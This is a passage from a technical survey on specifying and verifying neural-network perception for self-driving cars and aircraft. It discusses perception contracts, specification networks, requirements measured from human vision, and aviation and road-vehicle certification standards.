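Fog can change how often the estimates fall between 0 and 1.2d, but it does not affect the proof for the one-dimensional car, which shows only what happens when they do. Suppose that at d = 1 the estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.9 in clear weather, so all of them meet the contract. In fog, they are spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and three in eight break it. Fitting a new contract to the foggy images does not help. The estimates from those images average 0.1, so the new contract permits only estimates from 0 to 0.2, and just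 a quarter of them meet it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only while the images in use come from the same distribution as the samples. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show the effect of weather in a driving simulator. A car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, using LaneNet and the object detector YOLO. The team combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, which gives nine scenarios for each kind:

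| Weather | Safe with perfect perception | Safe with the networks | Safe with the networks and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fog and rain, level 1 (lightest) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Level 2 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Level 3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Level 4 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Level 5 (heaviest) | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The controllers were safe in all 54 scenarios when they received the true values, so the failures came from perception. But the 45 failures do not show how often bad weather causes accidents, because the team had searched for weather in which perception fails.

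The last column shows an attempt to use contracts while the car is driving, when the true state is unknown. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract and ask which states could have produced the current estimate. They train a second network to suggest a set of possible states, and the controller acts as though the car were in the most dangerous one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average driving time in them by only 2.8 per cent. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a related method, which predicts the likely error from the estimate.

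The team attributes the other 12 failures to moments when the true state was missing from the suggested set. On data not used in its training, the second network included the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The safety proof also assumes that a command that is safe in the most dangerous state is safe in every less dangerous one. That assumption is reasonable for braking, but a sharp turn that keeps a car at the left edge in its lane could push a car near the right edge out of it.

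The results also depended strongly on the controller. With correction, the simplest steering method was safe in all 15 scenarios with fog and rain, while the other two were safe in only 12 and 6. All three faced the same weather and used the same networks, so changing the controller may sometimes be an easier way to make a car safe in fog than improving its perception.

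## A second learned model as the definition of what the image shows

Engineers can test whether a network meets a perception contract but cannot prove it, because a verifier does not have the vehicle's true position. A second model can stand in for that position if an engineer can write the model into the property as a formula.

### A stop-sign detector in the precondition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the requirement that a self-driving car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. Since nobody can define a stop sign in pixels any more than a pedestrian, they propose training a separate network to recognise stop signs, which they call a specification network. Let f be the driving network, which answers "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate" for a camera image x, and let g be the specification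 network, which answers "yes" or "no". The property is

for all x, g(x) = "yes" implies f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can handle this because f and g consist of the same kind of arithmetic. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to give both networks the same image and search for an image for which g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate".

A specification network passes on its own errors, as the reference algorithms for video streaming do. Xie and colleagues therefore say that training it on different data from the driving network is crucial, and that it should preferably also have a different architecture and training settings. They suggest that companies could share such networks publicly, or that regulators and testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them.

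Their experiments leave out the braking and use classifiers. The property requires the classifier to output c whenever a detector for class c outputs "yes". They trained five pairs of networks for each of ten German road signs and each of the ten digits in MNIST. The networks are tiny. The sign classifiers have three hidden layers of 12 neurons, the sign detectors have three layers of five, and the sign images measure 16 by 16 pixels. The verifier proved the property for all the sign classifiers. For the digits, it ran out of time once and found counterexamples in every other case.

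The proofs for the signs cover every possible picture of that size, including random noise, which is surprising because nobody trained the networks to agree on noise. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains it. Another possible explanation is that such small detectors hardly ever output "yes", in which case the property holds because it applies to almost no pictures. The paper doesn't report how accurate the detectors are or whether the two networks in each pair learned from different data. For the digits, the two networks even have the same hidden layers.

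Most of the 2,200 verification tasks in the paper concern another use of a second network, which is to define the images that the first one can expect to meet. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually reproduces familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If A(x) is the reproduction of x, the precondition

|A(x)_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

limits a property to familiar images. Without it, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. With it, Xie and colleagues show two that they consider much more meaningful. This is a partial answer to the complaint that verifiers produce textureless images which experts reject.

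### When both networks miss the same sign

Suppose that engineers try both networks on 1,000 pictures of stop signs. The driving network fails to brake for 20 of them, and the detector misses 30. If the errors are independent, the expected number of signs that both networks miss is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.6.

But the errors may also be nested, so that the detector misses every sign for which the car fails to brake. Both networks then miss 20 signs. The expected numbers in full are:

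| | Independent errors | Nested errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the sign, car brakes | 950.6 | 970 |
| Detector finds the sign, car does not brake | 19.4 | 0 |
| Detector misses the sign, car brakes | 29.4 | 10 |
| Detector misses the sign, car does not brake | 0.6 | 20 |

The property applies only when the detector finds the sign. If the detector's errors are independent of the driving network's, the property exposes on average 19.4 of the driving network's 20 failures. But if the detector misses the sign in all 20 cases, the property exposes none of them, and a verifier might prove it for a car that fails to respond to one stop sign in 50.

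If a proof shows that the car brakes whenever the detector answers "yes", then any sign the car ignores must be one that the detector also misses. The driving network therefore misses no more signs than the detector does, which in this example is at most 30 in 1,000. This guarantee is useful, but the figure of 30 comes from testing the detector on labelled pictures, and the proof only extends it to the driving network.

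Training the detector and the driving network on different data therefore helps by making the verifier more likely to find a counterexample, not by making the proof more likely to succeed. If engineers then retrain the driving network until the property holds, they remove the errors that the detector can expose but may leave errors that both networks make.

Using different data does not guarantee independent errors either, since a sign covered in snow is hard for any camera network to recognize. Xie and colleagues did not measure how much their networks' errors overlap.

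The detector can also report a sign when there is none, for example when a billboard shows a picture of one. The property then requires the car to brake for the billboard, and a driving network that correctly keeps going violates it.

An engineer who trusts the detector enough to use it as a definition might also consider installing it in the car. If the two networks' errors are independent, a car that brakes whenever either network reports a sign would miss 0.6 signs in 1,000 instead of 20, but it would also brake for both networks' false alarms. If one network misses every sign that the other misses, the car would still miss 20.

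### A detector that reads the driving network's own layers

The detector that Cheng and colleagues built for Audi's network never receives the camera image. It is a small network that reads the neuron values in one of the driving network's last layers and reports whether the road bends strongly to the right. Let n stand for the values in that layer, h(n) for the detector's answer, and S(n) for the steering suggestion that the remaining layers calculate. The property is

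for all n in R, h(n) = "bends right" implies that S(n) is not far to the left.

The verifier has to analyse only the detector and the last few layers, so the team could handle a network that takes camera images as input. The region R contains all the neuron values recorded on the training images, which come from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. A runtime monitor must warn if a camera image taken on the road produces values outside R. Bounding R by only the lowest and highest value of each neuron often left it too large for a proof, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons.

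They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, provided the values stay in R and the detector is correct. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight in such a bend, and they suspect the network itself is at fault.

This detector is much less independent than a separate specification network. If glare removes all trace of the bend before the chosen layer, the detector and the steering calculation start from the same misleading values. The detector will probably report no bend, so the property will not apply to that image.

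A related limit is that engineers can use this method to write properties only about features that the driving network retains. A detector trained to find vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network which reduces an image to a few numbers tends to discard information it does not need to compute them. If the network wrongly discards something that matters for safety, engineers cannot specify that feature, although the detector's failure to train is at least a warning.

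Cheng and colleagues allow for an imperfect detector. They define γ as the probability that an image shows the bend but the detector misses it, and say that the proof holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on the training images that the detector misses. But γ is a share of all images, not of those with a bend. If one image in 100 shows a sharp right bend and the detector misses every one, γ is 0.01 and the guarantee is 99 per cent, although the proof covers no images with a bend.

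### Images drawn inside the proof

A second model can also work in the opposite direction, from the scene to the image. The verifier starts with a few numbers that describe the scene, the second model turns them into an image, and the perception network interprets it. Two benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition use this design. Because the true distance s is one of the verifier's inputs, the verifier can check the lane detector's requirement |s′ − s| ≤ r directly.

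Serrano and colleagues used the design for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They took 10,000 images from a driving simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 black and white pixels, and trained a generator G to draw the image for a given distance d and angle θ. If P is the perception network, the property is

for all d and θ in a given range, |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

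They divided the range into 400 cells and ran the verifier on each, which took eight and a half days. In a second experiment the marking could have a gap in it, and the generator had an extra input that controlled the width of the gap:

| Marking | Permitted error | Cells proved | Cells with a counterexample | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 0.25 m | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| With a gap | 0.5 m | 89 | 88 | 65 |

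A counterexample here is a position of the car, so an engineer would know where to collect more images. For the unbroken marking, the counterexamples lay close to the line at some angles and almost three metres away at others.

The proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can produce. In the first experiment it produces exactly one picture for each position, whereas a real camera would record different pictures in sun, in rain and at night. The generator may also draw the line slightly out of place, so a counterexample may result from its error rather than the perception network's. Its pictures scored 0.823 against the originals on a similarity measure that gives 1 for identical pictures. Serrano and colleagues trained the generator and the perception network on the same images, so anything those images lack is probably missing from both. For example, if no training image shows a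 wet road, the perception network has not learned to interpret one, and the generator will not produce the picture that would expose the problem.

A simulator that programmers have written does not depend on training data in this way. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, propose putting the simulator itself into the formula. If g turns a list of scene parameters s into an image and p is the perception network, the requirement is

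for all s, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε,

which means that the network must recover the parameters to within a tolerance ε. A pedestrian is then whatever the simulator draws when somebody asks it for a pedestrian. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that the images must look realistic and cover a sufficient variety of situations. Somebody must also write the simulator as a formula, and a realistic one may have thousands or millions of parameters.

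In Girard-Satabin and colleagues' demonstration, a short script draws white pixels, which represent obstacles, on black pictures of up to 7 by 7 pixels. The network has to signal the car to change direction if there is an obstacle in the lower half. One solver proved that the network never misses an obstacle, in 0.04 seconds for the smallest pictures and about seven minutes for the largest. Three other solvers ran out of time on the largest. As Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge, the obstacles here have an exact definition in pixels, so the example does not test the method on the problem it is meant to solve.

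Geometry can replace the simulator when the scene is simple enough. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) object that engineers have only tested learned camera models on samples. They studied a network that lands an aircraft from camera images, and described the camera with the standard equations for a pinhole camera. They represented the runway as two straight lines. For each of the 16 by 16 pixels, a group of neurons calculates whether a line crosses any of the pixel's four sides, and the pixel turns white if it does. They worked out the weights of these neurons by hand. Each line takes 68 neurons per pixel, or 17,408 for the whole image. They joined this camera network to the landing network and gave the result to an ordinary verifier.

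No training data went into the camera model, so it cannot share a blind spot with the landing network. But it leaves out noise, weather and anything on the runway, and it works only because a runway's edges are straight lines. Nobody has equations like these for a pedestrian. The analysis checks that the aircraft never enters one particular unsafe region, and it covers only two seconds of flight, in 20 steps, during which the aircraft travels 50 metres.

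### From an English sentence to a verifier's query

With all these methods, an engineer still has to write a formula. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, describe a pipeline that starts from a plain-English requirement. Most of the team works at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, including Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex. One of their examples is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The pipeline deals with such a sentence for one photograph at a time:

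1. A language model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT 5 Mini, extracts the object ("bird beak") and what should happen to it. For photographs, it must choose one of nine operations, which are removing the object, adding noise, raising or lowering the brightness or the contrast, rotating the object, and making it larger or smaller.
2. Grounding DINO, a vision model that finds objects from a description in words, draws a box around the beak.
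3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the pipeline stops and returns "unknown".
4. A program converts the box and the operation into a set B of altered photographs, in which only the pixels inside the box differ from the original.
5. An existing verifier checks the finished property.

For a photograph x and a classifier N, that property is

for all x′ in B, N(x′) = N(x).

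This is still local robustness, but the permitted change now affects a part of the picture that means something to people. The vision model also has an easier task than a specification network because it only has to find one beak in one photograph, not recognise beaks in every possible picture, and a person can check the result.

Elboher and colleagues tried the pipeline on photographs of 200 species of bird and on a table of credit applications, and judged the output of each step by hand:

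| Step | Birds | Credit applications |
|---|---|---|
| Language model names the right object or attribute | 85–98% | 98% |
| Language model names the right operation | 95–98% | 98–100% |
| Pipeline finds the right place, worst setting | 23% | – |
| Pipeline finds the right place, best setting | 55% | 100% |
| At least one of four settings finds the right place | 83% | – |

The paper does not give the number of requests, but all these percentages are consistent with a set of 40. Finding the right place is trivial for credit applications because each attribute has a fixed column. For the birds, the pipeline fails to find the right place almost half the time, even in the best setting. A user could reach the 83 per cent by looking at the results of all four settings and picking the right one, which the pipeline cannot do itself.

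In their abstract, Elboher and colleagues claim "high fidelity to user intent". That claim is fair for the language model but not for the whole pipeline. They do not report how many of the finished queries the verifier proved or refuted. They describe a version for sound recordings, with requirements such as detecting a siren over drilling noise, but did not build the part that locates the sounds.

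### Which mistakes a user can catch

A user who looks at the box will notice if it surrounds a branch instead of the beak. This check matters most when the box is on the background, because altering a patch of sky rarely changes the classifier's answer, so the verifier may well return a proof. A box around the whole bird is more likely to produce a counterexample, which would at least make somebody look again. The user can usually also tell from the box when the language model has extracted the wrong object.

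According to the published algorithm, the user approves only the location, so this check does not reveal a wrong operation. If the language model turns "hidden" into "add noise", the user will approve a correct box and may receive a proof of a different requirement. The language model chose the wrong operation for 2 to 5 per cent of the bird requests. It also has to choose one of the nine operations even if none of them fits, as with a requirement about fog. Showing the user a few of the altered photographs would expose most of these mistakes.

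Another mistake is in the formula itself. The sentence about the beak requires the bird to be "classified correctly", but the formula, like many robustness properties, uses the network's own prediction in place of a label. The bird classifier has an accuracy of 74.58 per cent, so for about one photograph in four the query requires it to keep making a wrong prediction. In the credit example, "younger than 50" becomes "at most 50". Anyone who can read the formulas would notice both mistakes, but the pipeline is meant for people who prefer not to write formulas.

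Experts make the same mistake when they write formulas by hand. Xie and colleagues describe their autoencoder property as requiring the network to classify familiar images "correctly with high confidence", but their formula requires only high confidence, even if the classification is wrong.

Researchers have tried to make the translation more reliable. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates English into temporal logic, which expresses what must always or eventually happen. Quansah and Bonnah point out that neural translators are fluent but don't guarantee correctness, and they use a verifier's results as the reward when training theirs. This should reduce formal errors, but a verifier cannot check whether the formula is what the person meant.

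*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes an approach to medical imaging that relies on people for that part. A language model turns clinical guidelines into logical rules, which a team of clinicians checks and corrects. They do this only once, whereas the user of the bird pipeline has to approve a box for every photograph. A vision-language model writes a report on each medical image, and a solver uses the rules to check that the diagnosis follows from the findings in the report. The solver never examines the image, so a diagnosis can pass this check even if the model overlooked a shadow on a lung and left it out of the report.

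## Requirements measured from human vision

Researchers can derive a requirement by measuring what people see, without asking them to write a formula or approve a box. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image that does not affect people's answers should not affect a network's either. An experiment with people determines how much change the network must tolerate, whereas the designers of robustness benchmarks choose the limit, ε, themselves.

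The 2022 study asked people directly, but an earlier version of the idea, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020), used a standard visibility formula to estimate how much random noise could be added to a street scene without anyone noticing. A small amount of noise made the object detector YOLO v4 mistake a sign for a traffic light and detect a car it had previously missed. But the formula accepted noise with a variance of up to 0.067. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range, which anyone would notice.

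### What people recognise in a fifth of a second

Brightening a dark photograph may help people to recognise the car in it, but brightening a bright one can hide the car. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how different the picture looks, not how far somebody turned up the brightness. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered picture. The visual change from a picture x to its altered version x′ is

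v(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

or 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture. A value of 1 means that nothing of the original survives.

The team started with 50 alterations from two software libraries. They kept the 31 that could vary continuously and matched a hazard on a checklist for computer vision, then tested eight of these, one for each type of hazard.

About 2,000 people took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. For each alteration, the team paired 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with altered versions. The team collected five answers for every picture, 80,000 in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

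The next step is to find the visual change at which people's accuracy detectably falls. Suppose that people are right about 95 per cent of the originals, and that the 5,000 answers for one alteration spread evenly over 20 ranges of visual change, 250 in each. A binomial test gives the probability of so few correct answers if the alteration had no effect:

| Visual change | Correct answers out of 250 | Accuracy | Probability by chance |
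|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 236 | 94.4% | 37% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 233 | 93.2% | 12% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 225 | 90.0% | 0.1% |

Chance could easily explain the first two results but not the third. The threshold t_c is therefore 0.85, the upper end of the third range, and the network must tolerate any visual change up to that value. (The paper prints the condition for the test as p ≥ 0.05, which contradicts its description in words. This example follows the description.)

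The team also smoothed the results before testing them. A second threshold, t_p, marks the point at which people's answers no longer match those for the originals as often as they do after the slightest changes. The real data gave these values:

| Alteration | t_c (accuracy) | t_p (same answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
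| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People still recognised cars in blurred photographs that retained hardly any of the original information, as measured by VIF, but colour jitter affected their recognition at about half that visual change. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a threshold for one alteration applies to another. Thresholds don't carry over to other kinds of picture either. For frost on CIFAR-10's small photographs, the threshold t_c was 0.61.

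The thresholds also depend on how many people take part. With ten times as many answers in the example, the fall to 93.2 per cent would be detectable and t_c would be 0.80. With fewer answers, t_c would rise and the network would have to tolerate more, even with no change in human vision. Hu and colleagues found that random subsets with 60 per cent of their data gave similar curves, but they did not show that a much larger or smaller experiment would do the same.

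### Two requirements about averages

Let f(x) be the network's answer and y(x) the right one. The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the network is right about altered pictures at least as often as about the originals:

Pr(f(x′) = y(x), given v(x, x′) ≤ t_c) ≥ Pr(f(x) = y(x)).

The second, prediction-preservation, needs no labels. It requires the network to keep its answer as often over the whole permitted range as it does after the slightest changes, which are those up to a small value ε:

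Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given v(x, x′) ≤ t_p) ≥ Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given v(x, x′) ≤ ε).

Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with three photographs and six versions of them with altered brightness. The network ResNet50 correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions, a third in each case, so it met the first requirement. It kept its answer for all three of the least altered versions but for only five of the six overall, so it failed the second.

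Unlike the properties that verifiers prove, these requirements do not apply to each input separately. A network may get some blurred pictures wrong that it had right before, as long as it now gets as many right that it had wrong.

### Why all 13 networks failed

The team tested 13 image classifiers on the car task, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The test is very strict, so this result is not as bad as it sounds.

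Let D be the network's accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the altered pictures, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate. The network passes if

D + 1.645σ ≤ 0.

For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, D was 0.45 percentage points and σ was 0.61. With that σ, the network could pass only if it was at least 1.0 point more accurate on the noisy pictures than on the originals. Its accuracy on the originals was about 99.53 per cent, so it would have needed more than 100 per cent on the noisy pictures.

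A network that noise did not affect at all would usually fail this test too, because a network's accuracy counts as affected until the data show that it does not fall. People would probably fail the same test, but their accuracy counts as unaffected until the data show a fall.

The measured drops in accuracy are therefore more informative than the number of failures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and in 7 of 24 cases the networks met the second requirement on the measured averages. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 8.0 points, and the larger drops are clear failures. Even the small drops could matter if few of the test pictures showed cars, because a network could then miss many of the cars and still classify nearly every picture correctly. The paper does not give the share of test pictures that showed cars.

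### Tested, not proved

Hu and colleagues call their requirements "machine-verifiable", but the program that checks them tests the network on randomly altered pictures, according to its documentation, *Requirement checking method*. In 2020 the team noted that testing can show that a network breaks such a requirement, but only formal verification could prove that it meets one.

Proving that a network meets the requirements would be difficult for two reasons. The requirements concern proportions of all the images the network might receive, and engineers have only a sample of those. The condition v(x, x′) ≤ t_c also relies on VIF, which is far more complicated than the linear conditions that verifiers usually accept.

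An engineer could still prove something narrower. For one labelled photograph, she could work out which strengths of blur stay below the human threshold and use a verifier to check whether the network gives the right answer for all of them. This would again be local robustness, but with a measured limit on the blur.

### What the comparison with people leaves out

The thresholds and labels come from people, so they do not depend on the network's behavior. If a network misses every car in heavily blurred pictures, checking correctness-preservation will reveal the error, even if the network makes it consistently. Activation patterns mined from the network could not be relied on to reveal it.

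But both requirements compare the network's performance on altered pictures with its own performance on the originals or on slightly altered ones. A network that misses every pedestrian under an umbrella, in clear and blurred pictures alike, can meet both requirements, because blurring doesn't change its answers or lower its accuracy. A program that always answers "no car" also meets both. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on the originals, and the experiment has already collected people's answers for those pictures.

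People also make mistakes. The participants had a fifth of a second to look, whereas a driver can look again, so the thresholds may be lower than an attentive driver's. Once an alteration is strong enough to affect people, the requirements no longer apply, even if a network could still recognise the object.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between people and neural networks with 7,718 participants, 14 image alterations and 16 categories of object. They measured accuracy over the whole range of visual change instead of stopping at a threshold. With Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks matched people over the whole range, but three were more accurate than people above a visual change of 0.85. The networks were furthest behind people on blur.

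In Tempe, the Uber car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg earlier than an attentive operator could have, so they would have exceeded a requirement to match human eyesight.

Shen and colleagues also found that people coped equally well with Gaussian noise and uniform noise, which look much the same, but most networks came closer to human performance with uniform noise. Testing a network with one kind of noise is therefore not enough, even if people cannot tell the two apart. Retraining a standard ResNet-50 on pictures with glass blur raised its average accuracy over the whole range from 47 to 65 per cent.

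Both studies cover only alterations that change pixels without moving anything. Their method does not apply to a pedestrian turning sideways or putting on a raincoat.

### From whole pictures to objects on the road

A car also has to know where an object is. In *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023), the method is extended to object detection by treating it as two tasks, finding an object and then classifying it. For precision, the share of reported objects that are right, the two parts multiply:

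precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of classifying what was found.

People do each task separately, so each task has its own threshold. The supplement *Reliability Requirements* applies the smaller threshold to detection as a whole. Up to that threshold, if neither precision decreases, their product cannot decrease either. But the product can rise even when one precision decreases. If the network's precision in finding objects falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and its other precision rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.7225.

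The team tried this on detecting people in ordinary photographs. Two detectors had the same average precision of 0.39, but scored differently on how far they met the two requirements, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Finding people | Classifying them |
|---|---|---|
| R101-C4 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| R101-DC5 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

An engineer can use this to decide which part to improve. Hu and colleagues leave formal verification to future work.

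Accuracy on single images is a poor guide to safety on the road, where a car's camera captures the same object many times. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The software stops tracking the car after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive images, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that misses the car in 1 per cent of images at random will almost never miss it 14 times in a row. A detector that misses only one car in 100, but misses that car in every image, can have the same accuracy on single images and will cause a crash with that car.

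Engineers can instead calculate the accuracy they need from the safety of the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a system that confirms a sign only after recognising it in a minimum number of images. If the system needs three out of five images, and the network has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising the sign in each, the system confirms 99.1 per cent of signs. In fog, the network would probably miss the sign in several images in a row, so the system would confirm fewer signs. The safety standard ISO 21448 also starts from the whole vehicle. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that the standard requires an acceptable remaining risk, from which engineers can derive targets such as a limit on how often a sensor reports objects that do not exist.

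Some measures of human performance relate more directly to safety. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses how often drivers miss obstacles and how far away the obstacles are when drivers detect them. An engineer can compare that detection distance with the train's stopping distance. If the train needs 800 metres to stop and a driver first sees a person on the track at 400 metres, a network that detects people at the same distance as the driver will also detect the person too late for the train to stop.

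## What certification rules ask of a requirement derived from the product

A requirement measured from human vision or mined from a network has no official standing until the people responsible for the product's safety accept it. Aviation has long had rules for this. Its main software standard, DO-178C (2011), requires developers to trace each software requirement to an aircraft system requirement and to show by testing that the software meets it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this work the foundation of aviation software certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as one way to get software approved, but a manufacturer may propose another.

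### Requirements that trace to nothing above them

If the system requirements specify that a program must check a sensor but not how often, the programmers have to choose a rate. Their choice becomes a requirement that doesn't trace to any system requirement. DO-178C calls such requirements "derived". Developers must record why each one exists and send it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, because nobody has considered it at that level yet.

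Research on taxiing uses "derived" in almost the opposite sense. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived their rules for TaxiNet from Boeing's limits on the aircraft, so each rule traces to a higher-level source. A mined property usually has no such source, because it comes from the network.

If Uber had worked under DO-178C and had mined the rule that objects classed as "other" never move, its developers would have had to give a reason for the rule beyond the fact that the software works this way. A safety engineer would probably have asked what happens when such an object does move. The procedure can therefore bring a dangerous mined property to someone able to recognise the danger.

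But she has to understand the property first. She could assess the distances and speeds that Prophecy's developers extracted from an ACAS Xu network, and might trace them to the lookup table that the network replaces. She could not do either with the 491 neurons in the minimal pattern for the digit 1.

The manufacturer's engineers review and accept each requirement. The regulator does not normally approve individual requirements, but decides whether the evidence as a whole shows compliance.

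### Requirements written from existing code

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, defines reverse engineering as "the process of developing higher level software data from existing software data" (quoted in Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*). Mining a specification from a finished program fits this definition.

The standard allows reverse engineering, but the results must meet the same objectives as requirements written in the usual order. The Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators from several countries, described common problems with the practice in its position paper CAST-18. The team's papers are not official policy. In 2009 the FAA paid for a study of the concerns in CAST-18. Verocel (2009), a company that took part in the study, cites writing source code before its requirements as an example of reverse engineering.

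The main danger is that a requirement written from code repeats the code's mistakes, and the code then passes every test based on that requirement. A rule mined from the braking network in the first section would have this flaw.

Regulators have nevertheless approved software developed this way. The case study for one published reverse-engineering framework was part of a library for the programming language Ada. The library had already received approval at Level A, the strictest level in DO-178C.

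CAST-18 concerns source code, but a neural network's source code is a poor guide to its design. The author of ordinary code may be able to explain what a line is for, whereas nobody chose the individual numbers in a trained network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, argues that neither a network's neurons and weights nor its lines of code represent design choices that an engineer could trace to particular requirements.

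He also warns that structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, does not work for networks, because 100 per cent is too easy to reach and reveals neither missing requirements nor missing data. For example, two tests of the braking network, at 5 and 40 metres, turn each of its two neurons both on and off. The network brakes with a force of 1.5 at 5 metres and 0 at 40 metres. Both results look reasonable, so the tests miss the weaker braking at close range.

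### Which rules for learned components are in force

Most of the documents written specifically for learned components are guidance, proposals or drafts:

| Document | Covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | machine learning in aviation | published guidance, latest version June 2026, not binding |
| EASA's first AI rules | AI that assists or cooperates with people in aviation | proposed November 2025, not in force by September 2026 |
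| ED-324/ARP6983 | learned components in aircraft and air traffic control | under development, according to a report published in June 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | road vehicles that are unsafe without any fault | published 2022, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | published 2024, voluntary |

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA asks in its concept paper for measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data, for stable behaviour in all the conditions the network is meant to handle, and for "requirements-based verification against a formal specification". If "formal" has its strict meaning here, a neural network that processes camera images could not fully comply, because nobody can write such a specification for it. A developer could still comply in part, for example by proving that the network is stable.

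According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA's first proposal for AI rules sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second is to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them when the article was published.

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing the standard ED-324/ARP6983 together. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, reports that the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, lists the standard as still under development.

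The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The draft permits learned components only up to Level C, and developers must use a hazard assessment to determine which level applies.

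The committee calls the process "objective based", meaning that it specifies what developers must show but leaves them some choice of method. Formal proofs could be one kind of evidence, as they already are for ordinary aircraft software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers of that software use proofs in place of some tests.

*Road vehicles.* ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It recognises insufficient specification as one cause, and the missing requirement about jaywalkers in Tempe is an example. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach to AI. Developers derive requirements for the learned component and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements, then assemble evidence to argue that the component is safe enough. Neither standard requires a formal proof. Carmakers may follow them by choice, or because a customer or regulator expects it.

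A mined property would have much the same status under all of these documents. An engineer could use it to help identify a hazard or as part of the evidence, but would still have to link it to the safety of the aircraft or car.

### Requirements that developers express as data

In ordinary software, low-level requirements connect a system's purpose to its code. In a learned component, the training data fill much of that role. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that the detailed design a machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs". Their draft therefore sets system-level requirements and uses them to guide performance, data quality and the development process.

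In Cofer's outline, developers use the requirements to define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. From this they decide what the training and test data must contain, and check that the data are complete and representative. They then train the network until it reaches a performance target.

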